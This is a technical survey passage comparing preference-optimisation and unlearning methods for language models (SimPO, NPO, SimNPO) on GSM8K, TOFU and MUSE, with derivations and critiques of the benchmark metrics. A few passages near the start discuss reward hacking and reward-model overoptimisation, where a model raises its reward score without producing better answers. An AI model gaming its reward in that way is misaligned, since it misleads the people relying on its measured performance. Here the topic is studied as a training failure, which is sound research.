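Meng and colleagues consider reward hacking possible in principle, meaning that a model could reach a low loss while giving degenerate answers. This did not happen in their properly tuned runs, but users of their released Llama 3 models reported a milder failure, in which the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The team then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct at three learning rates and tested it on GSM8K (mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge).

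| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat benchmark score by nine points and lowered the mathematics score by almost twenty. The model with the best chat score, which is also the one compared with DPO earlier, had lost a good deal of its earlier ability.

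A reference model would not have prevented this. In Jang and colleagues' tests, also with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the GSM8K score fell from 78.1% to 51.2% under DPO and to 56.6% under SimPO. DPO did preserve more general knowledge (58.1% on a corrected version of MMLU, against SimPO's 54.6%) and more skill at logic puzzles. With Gemma 2, by contrast, mathematics scores stayed within about a point of the original under both methods, and SimPO's learning rate made little difference.

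Meng and colleagues suggest that performance on mathematics falls because a preference loss can widen the gap between two answers without making the better one more likely. This would do the most harm where a correct and an incorrect solution differ by a single token. In a separate test, adding a supervised term on the preferred answer, as ORPO does, raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering much of the drop from the starting model's 68.7%. But it also lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%.

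### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Meng and colleagues proposed SimPO without deriving it from a reward-maximisation problem, as Rafailov and colleagues had done for DPO. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply a partial derivation. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. For each prompt, it maximises

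E[r(x, y)] + α H(π), where H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)]

The entropy H is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers, and α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + α log Z(x). In the Bradley-Terry model, the Z(x) terms cancel, as they do for DPO, and the loss for one pair becomes

−log σ( α log π(y_w|x) − α log π(y_l|x) )

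DPO gives the same loss if its reference model assigns every possible answer the same probability, because the reference terms then cancel. Dropping the reference model is therefore equivalent to using one under which a sensible reply and a string of random tokens are equally likely.

This loss is SimPO without length normalisation or a margin. Çağatan and Akgün add both afterwards and say that neither follows from the derivation. Length normalisation breaks the derivation because dividing α by the length of each answer also divides the Z(x) term, so the Z(x) terms no longer cancel when the two answers differ in length. The theory covers a version close to the one that did worst in Meng and colleagues' ablation, and it does not justify length normalisation, the component that mattered most.

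### What happens when training goes online

SimPO learns from a fixed set of answers. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether its underlying objective also works online, where the policy generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. One set of runs used the usual KL penalty, and the other replaced it with an entropy bonus divided by the answer's length, because a model could otherwise get a larger bonus just by generating longer answers.

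At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs with the KL penalty trained well. With the entropy bonus, models of every size soon overoptimised, meaning that they scored higher on the reward model without producing better summaries. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models, but the 1-billion model did just as well without the bonus, so the bonus was not what stabilised it. The 2.8-billion model overoptimised with all six sizes of bonus, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat the model it started from.

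The KL penalty and the entropy bonus treat unlikely text differently. Suppose the policy writes 20 tokens of nonsense that have a log-probability of −100 under both the policy and the reference model. The KL penalty is zero because the policy has not moved, but the entropy bonus is five times its coefficient because the log-probability averages −5 per token. As the policy drifts from its starting point, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, which the entropy bonus does not do.

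Çağatan and Akgün checked two other explanations. They limited the size of each update much more tightly, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still drifted and overoptimised. They also reversed the sign of the entropy bonus so that it discouraged randomness, which prevented the failure at 1 billion parameters but not at 2.8 billion. The entropy term therefore seems to be one cause of the problem but not the only one. The study covers one task with a single run of each configuration, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be partly chance.

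The experiments did not use SimPO's own loss, and SimPO's fixed data protect it from the failure seen in them. The loss directly raises the probability only of answers that someone has already preferred, so a nonsensical answer outside the dataset cannot be rewarded. Çağatan and Akgün believe the target margin also helps. During DPO training on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the reference model's contribution to the loss stayed within a narrow range, and they argue that a constant margin can replace it. But they plotted batch averages, and individual pairs may have varied far more. They also warn that combining a large margin with a high learning rate makes overoptimisation worse, and conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimisation in offline training.

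## NPO, which forgets with rejected answers only

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a less damaging replacement for gradient ascent, which maximizes the training loss on the forget set and soon ruins the model.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

For an answer y in the forget set, gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = log π(y|x)

This loss has no lower limit because a log-probability has none. Training can lower an answer's log-probability from −8.5 to −60 and still reduce the loss further by lowering it to −600.

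Gradient ascent's updates also grow as the model forgets a text. A model computes each token's probability p from a raw score called a logit, and a small rise in the logit raises log p by 1 − p times as much. Ordinary training therefore slows down as the model learns a text, since 1 − p is only 0.01 once p reaches 0.99. Gradient ascent lowers p, so its updates start small on a memorised text and are largest when the model has almost forgotten it.

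These updates change parameters that the model also uses for everything else. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to forget ten invented authors, its performance on other material soon dropped to zero. Its behaviour on the forgotten authors briefly came closer to that of a retrained model, then moved away. The output also degenerates. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked a model that had undergone gradient ascent about the profession of an author's father, and it repeated the word "narratives" over and over. Stopping early can prevent the collapse, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests the right moment to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

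### From DPO to NPO

A forget set supplies only one answer per prompt. NPO treats it as the rejected answer, deletes the preferred answer's log-ratio from DPO's loss and multiplies the remaining loss by 2/β:

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]) = (2/β) log(1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β)

The reference model π_ref is the model as it was before unlearning. The gradient is

∇L_NPO = W · ∇log π(y|x), with W = 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β)

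Gradient ascent has the same gradient as NPO, except that W is fixed at 1. NPO's weight also starts at 1 because of the factor of 2/β in the loss. The next table tracks the rejected answer from the first section, which has a log-probability of −8.5 under the reference model.

| log π | Fall from the start | Gradient ascent weight | NPO loss, β = 0.1 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 | NPO weight, β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
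| −8.5 | 0 | 1 | 13.86 | 1 | 1 |
| −15 | 6.5 | 1 | 8.40 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| −18.5 | 10 | 1 | 6.27 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| −38.5 | 30 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| −60 | 51.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

NPO's loss cannot fall below zero, and it approaches zero only as the answer's probability does. Training therefore has no stopping point, although the push to lower that probability gets weaker. NPO's weight is still 0.69 at −15, the retrained model's value in the first section's example. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) also argue that using the reference model divides the effort badly between easy and hard texts, so they developed SimNPO, a version without one.

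As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. If r is the log-ratio and βr is small, log(1 + e^(βr)) is approximately log 2 + βr/2, so the loss is approximately (2/β) log 2 + r. The first term is constant, and r differs from log π(y|x) only by the constant log π_ref(y|x). The last column of the table is close to this limit, and its weight is still 0.75 after r has fallen by 51.5.

### Linear and logarithmic divergence

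Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves away from the starting model far more slowly than gradient ascent does, but in a much simpler setting than a language model. They consider logistic regression with two classes and n forget examples, where the model has at least n parameters. The inputs must be linearly independent and nearly orthogonal, with inner products no larger than a constant divided by n. The inputs and starting parameters must also be bounded in size, and for NPO the step size η must be at most 1. After t steps, the distance from the starting model is

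Gradient ascent: between C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n

NPO: between C₁√n · log(C₂ηt/n + 1) and C₁√n · log(C₃ηt/n + 1)

The constants differ between the two lines and do not depend on t. "Distance" here means the total change in the model's logits on the forget examples.

Suppose an update with a weight of 1 always lowers a text's log-probability by 1. Gradient ascent then lowers it by 100 after 100 steps and by 1,000 after 1,000 steps, while NPO with β = 0.1 lowers it by about 29 and 53.

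The theorem explains why NPO gives a developer more time before the model breaks, but it does not show that NPO preserves other abilities, because it measures the model's movement only on the forget examples. Near-orthogonality is also a strong assumption for texts, which share most of their vocabulary and grammar. Zhang and colleagues looked at retained data in a small synthetic experiment with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Nearly every method they tried came very close to the retrained model on the forget examples. On the retained examples, gradient ascent kept drifting away from the retrained model, even with a loss term meant to prevent this, while NPO's drift levelled off with the same term.

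### The TOFU benchmark

For the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The three standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data (40, 200 or 400 questions). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning.

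Forget quality starts from a truth ratio for each question. GPT-4 paraphrased the correct answer and wrote five wrong answers in the same form, such as "Romance" where the author's genre is historical fiction. The truth ratio is

R = (average p of the wrong answers) / (p of the paraphrased correct answer)

where p is again the geometric mean probability per token. If the correct answer has p = 0.5 and the wrong ones average 0.2, R is 0.4, and the model evidently prefers the truth. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. It finds D, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, and converts it to a p-value, which is the forget quality. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test can't then tell the two models apart at the conventional threshold.

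Model utility combines three measures (the probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single very low result reduces it sharply. Eight results of 0.8 and one of 0.05 give a utility of 0.3, although their ordinary average is 0.72.

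### Why a high p-value is weak evidence of removal

A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference, and a test with few questions can miss a real one. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates forget quality as 2 exp(−nD²) for a forget set of n questions. If D is 0.2, forget quality is about 0.40 on the 1% task, 0.0007 on the 5% task and 2 × 10⁻⁷ on the 10% task, so the same mismatch passes easily on the smallest task and fails on the other two. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes forget quality as a measure of "detectability rather than magnitude".

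Maini and colleagues checked the test on three Llama 2 models that had undergone no unlearning. These are the p-values against the retrained model on the forget set:

| Model | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on all 200 authors | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Never fine-tuned on TOFU | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Random weights | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

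The second row shows that a low score doesn't prove that data remain. The model in that row was never trained on any of TOFU's authors and still failed two of the three tests, probably because the retrained model it was compared with had learned TOFU's style from the authors kept in its training data.

The truth ratio also does not measure the absolute likelihood of the answers. If unlearning makes both the right and wrong answers a thousand times less likely per token, R stays the same. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish could pass for this reason. Their own random model did not pass, but *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports a collapsed model that did. It scored 0.58 on the 1% task with a 3-billion-parameter model and was the only baseline to pass. Forget quality is therefore of little use without a measure of model utility.

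The score also depends on wording, because the test uses paraphrased answers. When Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B on the 1% task, forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, but the model still recited some of the original answers word for word. The score became much worse when they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases. Even 10⁻⁵ is below the 0.05 needed to pass, so this is a reason not to treat an improved score as partial forgetting.

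Even an exact match with the retrained model has limited meaning on TOFU. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that a retrained model predicts the forget-set answers fairly well from style alone, with a loss of about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 on new questions it had never learned. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4o classified 74% of another retrained model's answers about the forgotten authors as hallucinations. They doubt that someone who asks for erasure would want confident false statements instead.

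### NPO's original results

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on Llama 2 7B Chat, with ten passes through the forget set and five random seeds. The baselines included gradient ascent, DPO and KTO, some with a retain loss (ordinary training on the retain set).

On the 1% task, some baselines passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, and the three versions of NPO reached near-perfect forget quality with competitive model utility. On the 5% task, only NPO-based methods passed. On the 10% task, every baseline stayed below 0.05, and only NPO with a retain loss passed while preserving most of the model's utility. NPO's forget quality also plateaued, whereas gradient ascent's peaked at the sixth update on the 1% task and then fell steeply.

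Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. A company handling a real deletion request couldn't choose the epoch this way, because it would need the retrained model to compute forget quality. The choice matters less for NPO than for the other methods because NPO plateaus.

Baseline results vary between papers. Maini and colleagues found that gradient ascent and three other methods never passed on the 1% task, while some gradient-ascent models on the 5% task came very close to the retrained model in forget quality, though with poor utility. Zhang and colleagues found the 5% task harder for their baselines than the 1% task. They evaluated the 1% task after every update and averaged over five seeds, which may explain part of the difference. NPO's lead on the 10% task is the more convincing result, because the larger forget set makes the test stricter.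 Later work built on these 2024 results. Fan and colleagues, for example, use NPO with a retain loss as their main baseline.

### What the retain loss adds

Giving the retain loss more weight can improve forgetting as well as utility. On the 10% task, Zhang and colleagues varied λ, the weight of the retain loss relative to NPO's loss, from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until λ reached about 2 and then fell. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model writes fluent but wrong answers, much as a retrained model does. For example, when Yuan and colleagues asked their own NPO model to name an author born in Kuwait City, it answered "Fatima Al-Sabah" instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

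The retain loss matters more as the forget set grows. With λ = 1, NPO was the only method to pass when forgetting 20% or 30% of the authors, but its forget quality at 50% was about 0.001. Raising λ to 5 for the 50% task and to 12 for a 90% task brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. For all these larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues computed forget quality only on the questions from the standard 10% task, so the scores do not directly measure whether the model forgot the other authors.

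A retain loss is meant to protect the material it covers, but when Maini and colleagues paired one with gradient ascent on the 5% task, the model still quickly lost its knowledge of the retained invented authors. It lost less knowledge of real authors and almost none of world facts. The damage was greatest for material resembling the forget set, which is also where a suitable retain set matters most.

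### Tests by other groups

Yuan and colleagues compared NPO and gradient ascent on TOFU with the same retain losses. NPO lost utility more slowly on the larger tasks, but its forgetting levelled off despite extra training, as one would expect given its fading weight. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) likewise found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO.

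Yuan and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct forget 20 real people it had learned about during its original training. Both methods used a retain loss on 20 other people. In the table, "forgetting" is one minus the average of several measures of agreement with the original answers, and "utility" covers a third group of 20 people.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | GSM8K (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
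| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.30 | 0.61 | 75.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 27.1 | 7.4 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.21 | 69.3 | 0.0 |

NPO preserved most of the model's arithmetic ability but forgot less, and it did no better at protecting knowledge of other people. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, dropped to zero. Yuan and colleagues suspect this happened because TriviaQA's short questions and answers look too much like the forget set.

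Cho and colleagues tested more directly whether unlearned models match retrained ones. They sampled 100 answers per TOFU question from each model and measured how probable those answers were under the other model. NPO's model ended up far from the retrained one, while gradient ascent left the model further from it than before unlearning. For the question about the father's profession, a retrained model's most likely answer was "a professional videographer", with a log-probability of −1.2. The same answer had log-probabilities of −2.8 and −6.4 under two other retrained models, −25.1 under NPO, and −1,856 under gradient ascent. NPO had therefore suppressed even the wrong guesses that a model never trained on the facts would make. Cho and colleagues list NPO without a retain loss and trained only small added sets of weights, so they probably did not test the version that did best for Zhang and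 colleagues.

NPO can also fail when deletion requests arrive repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues had a model forget 1% of TOFU ten times in succession, with a new set of authors each time. With NPO, the model's utility fell to nearly zero within a few rounds, although NPO had worked when the model forgot 10% at once. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so NPO's weight returned to 1 at the start of every round, however far the model had already drifted. Keeping the original model as the reference throughout stabilised utility, but the developer then has to store a model that still contains all the data people have asked to have deleted.

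## SimNPO, the reference-free version of NPO

SimNPO (simple negative preference optimization) replaces NPO's log-ratio with SimPO's reward, the average log-probability per token. Fan and colleagues released it in October 2024 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS in 2025. They wanted to correct a fault in NPO that they call reference model bias. They say in the conference abstract that judging progress against the reference model can give a misleading impression of how well the model has forgotten each text.

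### Two complaints about the reference model

NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's log-probability has fallen since unlearning began. The same fall can be more than enough to unlearn an answer that started with a low probability, but too little for one the model had memorized. Fan and colleagues therefore criticize NPO for distributing its updates poorly between easy and hard examples. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues point out a related problem in preference training. DPO weakens its update as soon as the policy's log-probability gap between the better and worse answers exceeds the reference model's, even if the policy still gives the worse answer a higher probability.

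The first evidence for uneven effort concerns answer length. Fan and colleagues ran NPO on TOFU's 5% task, split the forget set by answer length, and found a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Each half has only 100 questions, so these p-values correspond to largest gaps of 11 and 9 questions between the two models' cumulative distributions. Both halves pass the test easily, and a difference of two questions is too small to show that NPO handles short answers worse.

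Fan and colleagues expect long answers to be easier to forget because, as Meng and colleagues had noted, models tend to generate long answers of low quality. That is a weak reason here, since GPT-4 wrote TOFU's answers. The paper's appendix has a better one. NPO works on an answer's summed log-probability, whose gradient is |y| times that of the average. If the average log-probability responds to each update in the same simple way for every answer, the number of steps that NPO needs to bring a memorised answer down to p = 0.5 is roughly proportional to

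(2^(β|y|) − 1)/(β|y|²)

When β|y| is small, this is close to a constant divided by |y|, so long answers are forgotten in fewer steps. But with β = 0.1, the formula gives a 5-token answer 1.3 times as many steps as a 50-token answer, and a 100-token answer more than eight times as many. This happens because NPO's weight shrinks with the total fall in log-probability, which can be large for a long answer even while each token is still fairly likely. So NPO treats lengths unequally, but it doesn't always favour long answers.

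A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Fan and colleagues split the 5% forget set in half and fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model on the retained authors and only one half. They then ran each method on both halves together.

| Measure | Before forgetting | NPO | SimNPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget quality, half the model had learned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, half it had never seen | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
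| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

NPO failed completely on the half that mattered, and its weights help explain why. Suppose two answers start with log-probabilities of −1 and −30, and training has brought both down to −40. With β = 0.1, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.04 and the second a weight of 0.54, although the model now assigns them the same probability. Training therefore does little to further lower the probability of the first answer, which the model originally rated as much more likely.

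The set-up is extreme, because few deletion requests would be half made up of data the model had never trained on. The measure is also sensitive. Even before forgetting, the test distinguished the starting model from the retrained model, although neither had trained on the second half.

The other complaint is that NPO begins as gradient ascent, because its weights all start at 1. Fan and colleagues found that most weights were still close to 1 during the first pass through the forget set, and that NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early passes. The first complaint applies only later in training, because NPO cannot favour some answers over others while their weights are equal.

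### What happens when the reference is deleted

The obvious repair is to take π_ref out of NPO's gradient. Setting it to zero in the weight gives

W = 2π^β/(π^β + 0) = 2

which is gradient ascent with steps twice as large. (Fan and colleagues give the constant as 1, but a constant only rescales the learning rate.) The weight faded under NPO because the formula compared a shrinking probability with a fixed one. With nothing left to compare, the fading disappears.

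One can also delete log π_ref from the loss rather than π_ref from the gradient. This amounts to setting π_ref to 1 and gives a weight of 2π^β/(π^β + 1), which still approaches zero as π does. However, π is the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9 and β is 0.1, a 5-token answer gets a weight of 0.97 and a 200-token answer gets 0.22, even though the model predicts each token equally well in both. A reference model would cancel most of this length effect. SimNPO doesn't have one, so it corrects for length by dividing log π by the number of tokens.

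### SimNPO's loss and gradient weight

The loss for one answer in the forget set is

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ)

The term (1/|y|) log π(y|x) is log p, where p is again the geometric mean probability per token. Since −log σ(−t) equals log(1 + eᵗ), the loss is also

L_SimNPO = (2/β) log(1 + e^γ p^β)

Its derivative with respect to log p is 2e^γ p^β/(1 + e^γ p^β). A change in log π(y|x) changes log p by 1/|y| as much, so the gradient is

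∇L_SimNPO = W′ · ∇log π(y|x), with W′ = (1/|y|) · 2e^γ p^β/(1 + e^γ p^β)

With γ = 0, the weight is 2p^β/(1 + p^β) divided by |y|. As *LACUNA* notes, this weight depends only on how likely the text is under the current model. SimNPO's loss, like NPO's, cannot fall below zero.

The table shows a 5-token answer and a 50-token answer as p falls from 0.9 to 0.3. It uses γ = 0, with β = 2.5 for SimNPO and β = 0.1 for NPO.

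| p | SimNPO, 5 tokens | SimNPO, 50 tokens | NPO, 5 tokens | NPO, 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 (start) | 0.174 | 0.017 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.73 | 0.008 |

SimNPO's weight drops to 11% of its starting value for both answers. NPO's weight drops to 73% for the short answer and below 1% for the long one.

Fan and colleagues describe SimNPO as giving priority to short answers, which they consider harder to forget. SimNPO does give more weight to each token in a short answer, but the total weight per answer is the same. For example, 5 tokens weighted at 0.174 each and 50 tokens weighted at 0.0174 each both add up to 0.87. Under NPO, each token starts with the same weight, so the 50-token answer starts with ten times the total weight of the 5-token answer.

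Gradient ascent pushes hardest on text that the model barely knows, because its push is proportional to 1 − p. SimNPO's dependence on p offsets this. For two 5-token answers with p = 0.9 and p = 0.3, multiplying each starting weight by 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.7 under NPO, so the less familiar answer gets seven times as much weight. Under SimNPO the products are 0.017 and 0.013. This more even weighting is an improvement, and it is consistent with the experiment on the half-learned forget set.

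SimNPO addresses the complaint about early steps less fully on well-memorised text. When p is close to 1, so is p^β, and the weight is about 1/|y| whatever the value of β. Before unlearning, the TOFU model's average p on the forget set was 0.99, which gives a weight of 0.987/|y| at β = 2.5. SimNPO therefore begins TOFU with gradient ascent, as NPO does, but divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length. Fan and colleagues' plots are consistent with this, showing larger weights for short answers in the first two passes and more uniform weights later.

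The decreasing weight still slows SimNPO as training continues. On the 5% task, the KL divergence from the starting model grew at a similar, roughly logarithmic rate under SimNPO and NPO, and much faster under gradient ascent. But SimNPO gives no better indication than NPO of where to stop. The rejected answer from the first section has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −8.5, so its weight starts at 0.021. At −15, the retrained model's value in that example, the weight is 0.0046. That is 22% of its starting value, compared with 69% for NPO, but training still lowers the answer's log-probability further.

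### Why the margin is usually zero

SimPO's margin γ separates a preferred answer from a rejected one. A forget set has no preferred answers, so in SimNPO the margin only makes the model suppress the text further. Raising γ increases the gradient weight proportionally more for answers that are already unlikely. For a 5-token answer with β = 2.5, raising γ from 0 to 2 roughly doubles the weight at a per-token probability of p = 0.9, from 0.174 to 0.34, and increases it more than fivefold at p = 0.3, from 0.019 to 0.107.

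Fan and colleagues tried different combinations of β and γ on the 5% task. For a given β, a larger γ reduced model utility. Forget quality dropped towards zero when γ was too large or β was too small. Stronger unlearning can lower forget quality because the model can overshoot the retrained one. Setting γ to zero gave the best balance between utility and forget quality at every β, and they made it the default. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that researchers often set γ to zero.

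### A test on Markov chains

With real text, nobody knows exactly what a model should predict after forgetting, so Fan and colleagues built a synthetic case in which the correct probabilities are known. They generated three groups of sequences from Markov chains with ten states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The retained sequences moved mostly among states 1 to 3, the first forget group among 4 to 6, and the second among 7 to 9. At each step, a sequence had a total probability of 0.2 of leaving its group's states.

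They trained a small four-layer GPT-2 model on 10,000 retained sequences and 5,000 from each forget group, then ran 50 updates of each unlearning method. They measured the result by the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true transition probabilities. A good method increases this divergence on the forget groups and keeps it small on the retained group.

In the first experiment, the second forget group had sequences of 5 states and the others had sequences of 20. The retrained model's divergence on the short group was 0.44. To reach that figure, NPO did more damage to the retained predictions than SimNPO. In the second experiment, all sequences had 20 states, but the model never saw the second forget group in its original training. When both methods did the same damage to the retained data, NPO left a wider gap between the two forget groups than SimNPO did.

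These results support both parts of the argument about uneven effort. The first result is better evidence on length than the two-question difference on TOFU. But the model is tiny, and its three groups share almost no structure, while the answers about TOFU's fictitious authors share vocabulary, grammar and format.

### TOFU results

Fan and colleagues ran the main TOFU tests with Llama 2 7B Chat. The last row for each task in the table gives p for the correct answers about retained authors.

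| Task and measure | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 5%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 5%, p of retained answers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 10%, forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 10%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 10%, p of retained answers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

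SimNPO leads on every measure, but its lead in forget quality on the 5% task is smaller than the p-values make it look. In a single run with 200 questions, p-values of 0.79 and 0.99 correspond to largest gaps of about 13 and 9 questions, and the test cannot distinguish either model from the retrained one. SimNPO's advantage is clearer on the 10% task, where it preserves considerably more of what the model knew about retained authors.

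Even there, SimNPO did worse than the original model on the invented authors it was meant to retain, although its utility score matches the original's 0.62. The probability of the correct answers about those authors fell from 0.99 to 0.76, and word overlap with those answers fell from 0.98 to 0.54. Higher probabilities and truth ratios for real authors and world facts offset these losses in the utility score.

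In the published results for the forgotten answers, the column headings are one minus the answer's probability and one minus the word overlap. These headings fit the numbers for the original and retrained models, but the numbers for the other models make sense only as the plain probability and overlap. Otherwise, gradient ascent would have left the answers perfectly intact. On this reading, the average probability of the forgotten answers in the 5% task is 0.15 under the retrained model, 0.06 under NPO and 0.03 under SimNPO. SimNPO is therefore further than NPO from the retrained model in absolute probability, even though it has better forget quality. This is possible because forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which ignores absolute likelihood.

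Sample answers show where SimNPO does better. Asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, both unlearned models replaced the real estate agent and the doctor with a research scientist and a counsellor. The retrained model also made up a pair of jobs. SimNPO's answer ended there, but NPO's continued with a stray German word and a remark about how hard it is to tell professions apart. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of extra text. NPO can make an answer less likely by raising the scores of unrelated tokens, which the model then produces with great confidence. SimNPO's loss doesn't rule this out either. When Fan and colleagues asked about another author's writing style, both models repeated the word "running".

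Fan and colleagues also weighted the retain loss differently for the two methods, which complicates the comparison. They searched values of this weight, λ, from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO. But SimNPO also divides the forgetting gradient by the answer's length. At the start of training, on memorised answers of more than 30 tokens, even SimNPO's smallest λ gives the retain loss more weight relative to the forget loss than NPO's largest does. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a heavier retain loss improved both of NPO's scores, up to a point. Some of SimNPO's advantage could therefore come from protecting the retained data more strongly.

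### MUSE and the distance from retraining

MUSE is a benchmark for removing news articles or the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter model. Unlike TOFU, it uses real text, and it also supplies a retrained model. Fan and colleagues report four measures:

- Verbatim memory is the overlap between the model's continuation of a passage from the forget set and the true continuation.
- Knowledge memory is the overlap between its answers and the correct answers to questions about a text. MUSE measures it separately for forgotten and retained material.
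- Privacy leakage tests whether an observer could tell that the forget set was in the training data. The observer tries to separate forgotten texts from similar unseen ones by how likely the model finds them. The score is the percentage difference from the result with the retrained model, so zero is ideal.

A strongly negative leakage score means that the forgotten texts still look like training data, while a strongly positive one means that the model assigns them an unusually low probability, which also reveals that someone tried to remove them.

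| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge, forgotten | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, original | 58.29 | 62.93 | −98.71 | 54.31 |
| News, retrained | 20.75 | 33.32 | 0.00 | 53.79 |
| News, NPO | 2.53 | 56.93 | 108.91 | 37.58 |
| News, SimNPO | 2.34 | 44.84 | 72.93 | 39.65 |
| Books, original | 99.56 | 58.32 | −56.32 | 67.01 |
| Books, retrained | 14.30 | 28.90 | 0.00 | 74.50 |
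| Books, NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | −31.17 | 23.71 |
| Books, SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | −19.82 | 48.27 |

The preprint's text gives SimNPO's leakage on Books as −31.17, while its table gives −19.82. The model card from OPTML-Group, which released the trained SimNPO model, lists −31.17 as NPO's score, so the error is in the text.

SimNPO does better than NPO in both settings, most clearly in how much it retains on Books, but it is still far from the retrained model. On News, it removes about 61% of the difference in knowledge between the original and retrained models, compared with 20% for NPO. Yet it recites far less of the articles than a model that never trained on them, so it has lost the wording but kept much of the content. The leakage score of 72.93 is also consistent with this loss of wording, since the model now assigns the forgotten articles a lower probability than comparable articles it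 was not trained on.

On Books, SimNPO also removes too much knowledge. The retrained model scores 28.90 on questions about the forgotten books, while the unlearned models score zero, an error of almost 29 points when measured against retraining.

A ruined model can also get a good leakage score. Gradient ascent scored 20.14 on News, much closer to zero than SimNPO's score, but it left the model with no knowledge of either the forgotten or the retained material.

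Fan and colleagues tuned SimNPO's β, λ and γ on MUSE but ran the other methods with the benchmark's own settings. NPO might have done better with the same tuning. The released Books model uses λ = 1.0, outside the preprint's stated range of 0.05 to 0.25, so the published account of the tuning is incomplete. SimNPO kept its lead on News across several successive deletion requests.

### WMDP and general knowledge

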